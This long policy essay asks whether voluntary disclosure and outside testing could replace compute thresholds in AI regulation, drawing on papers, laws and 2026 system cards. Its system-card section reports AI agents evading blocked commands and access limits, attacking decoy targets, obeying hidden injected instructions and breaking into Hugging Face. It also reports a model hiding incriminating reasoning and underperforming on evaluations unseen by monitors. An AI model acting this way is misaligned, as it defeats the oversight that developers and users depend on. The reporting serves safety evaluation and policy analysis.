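# Can voluntary disclosure and third-party evaluation replace fixed thresholds in AI regulation?

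## What thresholds, disclosure and outside evaluation each do

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide which developers owe special duties, and so far they have mostly used a fixed threshold, a number written into the rule. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced models, both pick out developers mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Critics object that such thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep learning to do more with less computation. They would rather rely on what companies publish about their models and on testing by outsiders, which should follow a model's abilities more closely. Whether these could replace the threshold depends on what each instrument does, which is easiest to see in a single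 case.

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations, about as many as 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform in a year at full speed. The model will turn out to be very good at finding security flaws in software, but nobody knows this yet.

Under a rule with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the company can tell from its compute budget, months before the model exists, that the rule will apply. It notifies the regulator, reports how it guards the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and later hands over its test results. But the same duties would apply to a model trained with as much compute that could only write poetry.

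With voluntary disclosure and no rule, a company might publish a system card at launch, a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Readers might learn from it that the model solved most of a set of hacking exercises and that a filter blocks malicious requests. They know this because the company ran those tests and chose to publish the results, and so far they have only the company's word for how well the filter works.

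An outside test would provide better evidence about a claim in the system card than the company's word. For example, the company might lend the model to a testing firm three weeks before launch, and the testers might discover that the filter fails when they split a malicious request into harmless-looking steps. But somebody would first have to decide that this model deserved three weeks of scarce expert time, and the company would have to give the testers access.

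If a rival reached the same hacking ability with 8 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover its model, but the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would. The rival may or may not disclose the ability in its system card, and an outside tester would find it only if someone arranged the test.

### The three instruments

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares some quantity with a set value and places whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The quantity may describe the developer (its headcount or revenue), the resources used to build the model (compute or money), the model itself (a benchmark score) or its impact. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In every version, the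 threshold determines whom the rule covers.

Disclosure affects what people outside the company know. Developers usually disclose through model documentation (model cards, system cards and transparency reports), which describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Disclosure is voluntary where no law requires it. It may also be selective, when a company publishes only the favourable information and so misleads readers even though every statement is true.

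Third-party evaluation is testing of a model or its safeguards by a body outside the company that built it, and it provides evidence about whether the company's claims are true. When testers try to make the model fail or cause harm, this is called external adversarial testing, or external red-teaming. An audit is broader because auditors use non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accordingly focuses on assessing companies' safety and security practices. A tester might show that a model refuses dangerous requests without learning whether the company keeps the model's weights secure.

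In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine four proposals: disclosure, registration (developers tell the government about their models), licensing (developers need permission) and auditing. They add that these categories are malleable in practice. Any of the four may need a threshold to determine whom it applies to.

### Triggers and limits

A threshold in a rule can be a trigger, which places further duties on whoever crosses it, or a limit, which is illegal to exceed. For example, a US bank with $250 billion in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve but can keep operating, while a children's product with more than 100 parts per million of lead in an accessible part breaks the law. Bommasani and colleagues use both cases as examples of thresholds and say little about the difference, but it matters a good deal to whether disclosure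 and outside evaluation can replace fixed thresholds.

Some industries set several thresholds for the same risk. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between such thresholds, regulators commonly expect operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

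The compute thresholds that governments have adopted for AI trigger duties for developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out these duties. The 2023 US executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they protected model weights and share red-teaming results. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Neither text forbids training a larger model.

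This weakens the common complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger. The complaint would be close to decisive against a limit, because a crude limit stops harmless work outright, whereas a crude trigger only puts the developer of a harmless model to some expense. Critics of compute thresholds do best to concentrate on a trigger's more serious error, which occurs when a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody is obliged to examine it.

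### Compute, capability and risk

Thresholds also differ in what they measure, and Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on an ability, such as substantial help in making a weapon, at which developers must add safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

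Regulators care about risk, but risk is harder to measure than capability or compute. A company can add up its computing operations, has to work harder to evaluate capabilities, and can barely estimate risk at all. Compute is a rough indicator of capability, though, and capability is an imperfect indicator of risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared.

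Koessler and colleagues therefore give each threshold its own function. Compute serves as an initial filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, and capability serves as the main trigger for safety measures. Risk would be the ideal basis for decisions, but while risk estimates remain so unreliable, it should mostly help companies decide where to set their capability thresholds. To do this, a company would first state the risk it will accept, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Koessler and colleagues noticed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely the harm was, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

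Capability thresholds in company policies usually work as conditional limits, meaning a model may not go ahead until adequate safeguards are in place. Thresholds can also simply be triggers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order contains no compute figure, but it still relies on a threshold, because the evaluation exists to separate covered models from the rest.

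### What it would take to replace a threshold

One regulatory instrument can replace another only if it does the other's job without relying on it. A law could require outsiders to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and base each model's required safeguards on the results. The tests would matter more than the threshold, but they would not replace it, because the threshold would still determine which models are tested.

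A measure can be a better guide to danger than a fixed threshold and still be unable to replace it. Koessler and colleagues consider capability evaluations a better guide to danger than compute, but they still keep compute as the filter. They conclude that compute, capability and risk thresholds "are not substitutes for each other". Their conclusion doesn't cover disclosure, but it suggests a fair test, which is to list the jobs that a fixed threshold does and ask whether something else could do each one alone. Disclosure or outside evaluation might then replace a threshold for some jobs but not others.

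The most obvious function of a threshold is to select which developers have special duties. Without one, those duties would apply to every university laboratory that trains a model, or to nobody. A threshold spares small developers the burden and lets a regulator focus its limited attention on a few large ones. Under voluntary disclosure, companies select themselves, which may work well only if the companies with the most dangerous models are also the most forthcoming.

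A threshold can also give developers notice of their duties before training ends. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can evaluate a model only once it exists and count users only after release. Some duties make no sense if the developer learns of them late. A regulator can hardly expect a company to have followed rules on training data, for example, if the company discovers after launch that they applied. For this reason, Heim and Koessler argue that capability evaluations cannot, at least for now, serve as the initial filter.

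A published number gives companies legal certainty because they can predict whether the rule will cover them. Early notice does not guarantee this, since a developer might hear about a rule early and still be unable to work out whether it applies. The 2026 order has no such number. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer objects that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers will not know whether the order covers the model they are training. The EU accepts a little uncertainty in exchange for flexibility. Its 10^25 line creates a presumption, and the regulator may also weigh other criteria, including benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

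Finally, a good threshold is easy to check. Of the four jobs, this is where compute's advantage is least certain. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is simple to calculate and that outsiders, such as the firms that rent out computing power, could verify it without exposing trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that checking compute may require monitoring the machines, whereas outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of a risk evaluation. They also note that an earlier New York AI rule let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them, and very few decided that it did.

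### From model cards to the White House accord

Disclosure came before thresholds. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, later expanded the format into system cards that can exceed a hundred pages.

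President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first prominent compute threshold in October 2023, with a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts. The EU's threshold has lasted longer. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies also voluntarily committed to setting their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

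In 2026 the US government turned to voluntary commitments in earnest. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The June order expressly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration finalised the resulting framework in August but withheld it from the public, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October Conner still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI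 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

People disagree about how voluntary these arrangements are. Conner, who works for a think tank critical of the administration, had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme was voluntary in name only. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, which removed them from public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. If Conner is right, the American experiment of 2026 is a weaker test of voluntary arrangements than it appears, because the companies had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

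### Four positions and five disagreements

Defenders of fixed compute thresholds argue that no other available measure can filter models as early and as cheaply. Advocates of voluntary disclosure reply that companies can revise their documentation with every release, while only the legislature can change a number in a statute. Supporters of third-party evaluation and audit would rather have outsiders check what companies claim and do. Others would keep a threshold to decide which companies the law covers, and require disclosure and evaluation from all of them.

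These camps disagree on five questions. How quickly do better training methods let developers build capable models using less compute than a FLOP threshold? What do companies leave out when they write about their own models? How much are evaluators allowed to see, and who chooses them? Are evaluations finished in time to inform decisions, and do their results still hold once people are using the model? Do companies keep promises that no law enforces?

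## The case for fixed compute thresholds

The people who defend compute thresholds do not think that compute measures danger well. Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as a first filter, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make much the same case at greater length. Lennart Heim helped to write both papers, so it is fairest to treat them as a single argument. It runs roughly as follows:

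1. Among general-purpose models, those trained with more compute are generally more capable.
2. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts.
3. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards against data-centre records.
4. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule also makes its model less capable.
5. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers.
6. No other measure available today has all of these properties.
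7. So compute is the best basis for choosing which models to examine first.

Without the claim about other measures, the argument would show only that compute is convenient. The conclusion is also narrow because it covers which models to examine but not what a developer must do if the examination goes badly.

### From compute to capability

Most of the dispute is about the link between compute and capability. As developers use more compute to train a model, its loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Ability at practical tasks usually improves as loss falls, but much less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped.

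Pistillo and colleagues treat such jumps as a reason to have a threshold. If nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have, a model larger than any before it should be examined, whatever its developer expects to find. On this view, it made sense for the 2023 US executive order to set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which no known model had then reached. The EU's lower threshold also covered models already at the frontier, such as GPT-4. Either choice is defensible as a precaution, but only while the threshold stays close to the frontier, so it must be updated as models grow.

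### How developers count compute

For the language models that these laws mostly concern, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

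Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens when it plans the training run, so it can know months in advance whether the model will cross the threshold.

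Whether a model near the threshold crosses it can depend on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text. A recital of the EU's Act also includes the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, though Heim and Koessler knew of a case where it added about 14 per cent (and of a small robotics model where it added far more). An extra 14 per cent would take the first model described above to 1.03 × 10^25, over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would still exclude fine-tuning. They argue that scaling laws are based on pre-training compute alone, and that other developers often fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep updating the total. Counting only pre-training is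 easier, but it also helps a company that wants to stay just below the threshold.

### What outsiders could check

A second way to count operations is to start from the hardware. An A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, but chips rarely run at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the developer of the 15-trillion-token model would need about 10,000 chips for twelve weeks, or about 20 million chip-hours.

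Companies that rent out computing power already bill by the chip-hour, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so they could report that figure to a regulator. But the bill wouldn't show how fast the chips ran. If a customer used 20 million chip-hours with the chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a regulator could conclude only that the customer had performed at most 2.3 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the EU's threshold, but the true figure would be below it. Billing records would expose a company that concealed a run ten times over the threshold, but would reveal little about whether a company close to the threshold had crossed it. A developer that owns its data centres would have no such records for a regulator to check.

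Such checks may also need a compute threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that two American proposals for identifying data-centre customers, one in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and one from the Commerce Department, would have covered only customers using large amounts of compute. They were limited in this way because checking every customer would have been a huge burden. A government that gave up compute thresholds would therefore probably lose some of the records that make compute easy to verify.

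### Escaping the rule, and who can afford to be under it

A company can avoid a threshold based on a benchmark score by training its model to do badly on that benchmark while leaving it just as able at everything else. Getting under a compute threshold with the same training methods would make the model much weaker overall. To bring a model trained with 10^26 operations under 10^25, the company would have to cut more than nine-tenths of the training compute.

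This protection is weak near the threshold. The developer of the 20-trillion-token model could get below 10^25 by dropping about a sixth of the text, probably with only a slight loss in ability. This evasion seems fairly harmless, because a model just under the threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it, and any threshold would put some models on the wrong side. Better training methods are a more serious problem because they lower the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler call them natural progress and distinguish them from deliberate circumvention, but they can still cause a regulator to miss a dangerous model, even if its developer acted in good faith.

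How well a fixed threshold protects small developers depends heavily on where it is set. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A university laboratory won't spend $7 million on one model, but a well-funded start-up might. The case that thresholds spare small developers is therefore much stronger at the old American threshold of 10^26 than at the European one of 10^25, and it weakens at both as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's drafters tried to address this by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

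### Why not measure capability directly?

Heim and Koessler graded eleven measures that a regulator might use. The grades are their own first-pass judgements, and four of the eleven show how the argument works:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
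| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute's greatest weakness as a threshold metric is its correlation with risk, but it has offsetting strengths on other criteria. Whether those strengths justify using it depends on what the threshold is for. Compute would be a very poor basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

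Defenders of fixed thresholds have a better case when the thresholds are used to decide which models to examine. Pistillo and colleagues observe that there is no standard way to test what a model can do, that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and that two evaluators may disagree. If coverage depended on a capability score, a small difference between two evaluators' results could decide whether the law applied. Evaluators can also show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

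Another argument for compute thresholds is the expense of regulating without them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence from late 2024, argues that without a filter, governments would have to require costly tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no risk, and that only the largest companies could afford them. This argument doesn't apply to critics who would use some other threshold as the filter. It is hard to answer for anyone who wants to rely on capability testing alone, because regulators cannot use test results to choose which models to test unless somebody has already tested them all.

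### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have a general account of when the law should use fixed numbers. A rule settles in advance what the law requires ("no lorries over 40 tonnes on this bridge"), while a standard leaves that to be decided case by case ("no lorries too heavy for this bridge"). Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out beforehand what they should require, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

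A rule saves money overall when it applies to many similar cases. Suppose a good rule about AI models costs $10 million more to write than a standard, mostly because of research, but $500,000 less per model to apply. The rule becomes the cheaper choice after 20 models. If it only ever covers five, the extra cost of writing it will be four times the savings.

Kaplow's reasoning supports regulating frontier models with a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, which seems to weaken the case for compute thresholds. Frontier models are few and differ a good deal from one another. One company may sell access to its model through a filtered service while another lets anyone download the weights. A rule listing the right safeguards for all of them would take a great deal of work to write and would fit few of them.

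The defenders can accept all of this, because they want the threshold only to sort models and would leave the judgement to the next stage. I think this reply succeeds, because the two stages involve very different numbers of models. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 operations, and none was known to have passed 10^26. Somebody has to ask the same question of each of those models, whether it needs attention, so a rule suits the sorting. The few that pass the threshold need individual judgement, and a standard is better for that.

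A fixed threshold also fits Kaplow's second point, that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply, before acting, what it requires. A start-up can work out in minutes whether it will use more than 10^25 operations. It would need lawyers and a testing team to work out whether its model has "high-impact capabilities", the standard that the EU's number stands in for. The certainty of a number therefore gives the most help to developers the law does not cover.

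None of this shows that governments picked the right number. Kaplow says a rule takes a lot of work to make because someone has to do the research behind it, but a government can make one with less work by skipping the research.

### The proxy objection

In the best-known attack on compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Her main objection is that a count of operations measures how much work went into a model, not how the model behaves. If two developers use the same compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the threshold treats the two models alike.

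Hooker also argues that the link between compute and capability is weakening. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. She doesn't think scaling laws justify the threshold, because researchers have shown them to hold only for loss, while regulators need to predict particular dangerous abilities. Pistillo and colleagues treat jumps in capability as a reason for caution, but Hooker sees them as a reason to doubt that anyone can set the threshold at the right level.

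The evidence about small models is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same as training a model with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Comparing models by size can therefore exaggerate how much compute the smaller one saved. Hooker's examples also mostly compare newer models with older ones. They show that developers get more from the same compute each year, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. They don't show that compute fails to identify the strongest models at any one time, and Transformer wrote in 2024 that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

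A first filter should treat the two equally large models in her example alike, because the regulator would want to examine whether the safety training worked.

Hooker's own proposal keeps a threshold. She would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that governments care about, and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent each year. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the line moves as incomes do. Kaplow separates whether a law is fixed in advance from whether it is simple. By that distinction, Hooker's index is still largely a rule, though more complicated than a compute threshold. It would track risk better than compute does, but a developer could not tell before training whether its model would face extra scrutiny, because that would depend on later test scores and on what its rivals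 released.

### How crude a first filter may be

Defenders of compute thresholds generally reply to Hooker that a first filter can be crude if later steps correct its mistakes. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a duty to register with the government, where a company included by mistake would have to do some unnecessary paperwork. The EU requires more than paperwork, but it allows a provider whose model crosses the threshold to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

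All of these corrections apply only to models that cross the threshold. Suppose that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and that ten of them are dangerous. Thirty cross the threshold, including eight of the ten. Evaluators then test 30 models instead of 1,000 and clear the 22 harmless ones, whose developers have lost little. Evaluators never test the other two dangerous models, however good their tests are.

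A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but require more testing, and Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements to a model. They expected these improvements to stay limited and doubted that an improved model would catch up with rivals trained on far more compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could happen, because a company can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when people use it. The strength of the reply to Hooker depends on how quickly this causes the threshold to miss dangerous models.

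### What the defenders concede

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, leave the choice of safeguards mostly to later tests and accept that most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all. Copyright and privacy problems arise with models of every size, and discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model. They also say that compute could stop being a useful proxy altogether if scaling laws no longer held.

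Supporters of compute thresholds also concede that some dangerous models need very little compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers made it search for them instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for specialised biological models, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit such models, because data quality matters more in that field and far more developers can afford the compute.

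Finally, the best advocates of fixed thresholds agree that someone has to keep updating the number, so the thresholds they defend are fixed only between revisions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts Heim and Koessler's case for using compute thresholds as a first filter, but finds that any unchanging threshold will cover more and more models.

The EU has gone furthest in allowing for dangerous models below the compute threshold, because the European Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. To use that power, the Commission has to learn that the model is dangerous. The AI Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models below the threshold to keep documentation too, and the Commission can request it. But the threshold doesn't single out any of those models, so the Commission may first need a reason to ask.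 That reason could come from a developer's voluntary disclosures or from outsiders' own tests of the model.

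## The case for voluntary disclosure

The strongest case for voluntary disclosure is that a developer's own documentation could serve much of the compute threshold's purpose, because it describes the model itself. It could also alert a regulator to a dangerous model below the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A compute threshold has to treat the two alike because they are the same model, but a company deciding which of them its staff may use needs to know how they differ.

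Developers can also update their documentation more often than legislatures amend statutes. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later days that month. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eleven weeks after the first, on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had never before released a model that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also reported that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and that it had made them more cautious in response.

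Voluntary disclosure also doesn't require a new law. A company can publish a system card in a country with no AI legislation, and readers anywhere can use it.

### Inside a frontier system card

The card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much a company will publish about one model. The card is partly required by California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. But companies published such cards for years before that law, and much of this one, such as the chapters on health advice and factual errors, has little to do with catastrophic risk.

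The card opens with OpenAI's determination that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set the "Critical" capability threshold for itself, so even this voluntary document depends on a threshold.

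In response to the finding, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model for internal deployment, isolated the model more strictly, and monitored everything it did with tools, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. New models must also pass a set of alignment tests before employees may use them, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. It then extended similar monitoring to outside customers whenever the model uses tools.

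OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and usually compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a second model blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar, and the testers checked whether the agent tried anyway. In another, they gave the agent extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy target outside the assigned task. OpenAI designed that test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on the same kind of exercise.

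| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the decoy in a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Obeys malicious instructions hidden in outside content, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

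These rates do not predict ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult and ran most of its own without the safeguards that customers get. It also warns that a score of zero on the decoy test is limited evidence, since the test had only two planted targets.

The last row comes from a test by Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, using 1,810 selected attacks. Astra had a better result in OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, resisting 99.79 per cent of attacks. The two numbers measure different things, because OpenAI counted single attempts and Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen would succeed. But at OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21 per cent, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed is only about 3 per cent. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably harder to resist than OpenAI's,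 and readers can tell this only because OpenAI published both results.

OpenAI also includes sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. Anthropic's September card also contains an outside contribution, a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) explains that it drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

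OpenAI also reports bad news that a company would have left out if it only wanted to advertise its model. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to leave incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

The card gives far less information about how OpenAI made the model. The section on data and training says little more than that OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. It does not list the datasets or give the parameter count or training compute, so readers cannot tell whether Astra crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations or the old American one of 10^26. Anthropic was no more open about an earlier release. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Claude Mythos 5 and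 Claude Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Advocates of disclosure can reply that test results matter more than inputs. They may be right, but regulators who gave up compute thresholds could not count on system cards for compute figures.

OpenAI also points out a gap in its own testing. Its employees had noticed agents belonging to the same user contacting one another, but none of the card's measurements cover this behaviour.

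### Who can act on a system card

Customers can use these results directly. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy, which tells it when to stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions in the office tests fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but the rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it). A firm that wants an agent to handle confidential files can conclude that it needs other protection. An insurer could use the same figures, or Gray Swan's, as a starting point for setting the premium of a firm that lets an agent read email from strangers.

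Researchers can argue with what a company publishes. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported in the system card that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Three days later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had defined the measure confusingly and had barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, an objection nobody could have raised against a compute figure.

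Anthropic's longer risk reports make this sort of criticism easier. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative, so an outsider who doubts the conclusion can say which claim fails. The report then lists ways the company might be wrong.

A voluntary statement can also have legal consequences, even if no AI law required the company to make it. A customer who relied on a false statement about a model's safeguards may be able to sue, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. This legal risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend saying less.

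All of these people have to wait until the company publishes. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it released the model, when its own staff had already been using it. With a compute threshold, a regulator can learn of a model months earlier, before training begins. Companies could narrow this gap, but not close it, by reporting on a schedule instead of at each launch. Anthropic's August report includes notes on how it covers unreleased models.

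### Why silence may reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if buyers are suspicious enough, even firms with fairly bad news will disclose it, because silence would make them look worse. This is a reply to the most serious doubt about voluntary disclosure, that careless companies will keep quiet.

Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any firm can prove its score. Buyers first assume that a silent firm is average, with a score of 50. Every firm above 50 is then better off disclosing, and does so. The remaining silent firms average 25, so buyers lower their guess to 25, and the firms above 25 disclose too. The next guess is 12.5. After five rounds, only firms scoring about 3 or less are still silent, and the process continues until almost every firm has disclosed.

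The rounds only illustrate the result. If every firm below some score *q* stays silent, buyers will expect a silent firm to score *q*/2. A firm just below *q* could almost double the score buyers expect of it by disclosing, so it will, and the silent group shrinks. The only value of *q* at which nobody has a reason to change course is zero.

If AI companies behaved like this, voluntary disclosure could replace thresholds as the way to select which developers to examine. A regulator could start with the companies that said nothing, so it would not have to rely on the most dangerous ones being the most forthcoming. The argument would also help explain why OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor. Readers who expect a frontier developer to test for this would suspect bad results if none were published.

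The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Disclosure costs the firm nothing, and buyers can verify what it discloses.
2. Buyers know that the firm has the information.
3. Buyers infer the worst when a firm stays silent.

None of the three assumptions is safe to make about AI companies, and if any of them fails, some firms can profit by keeping quiet. Researchers have studied how disclosure works in other settings, where some of these assumptions hold.

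### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades on cards to display in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s earned a B, and a score in the 70s earned a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let them choose.

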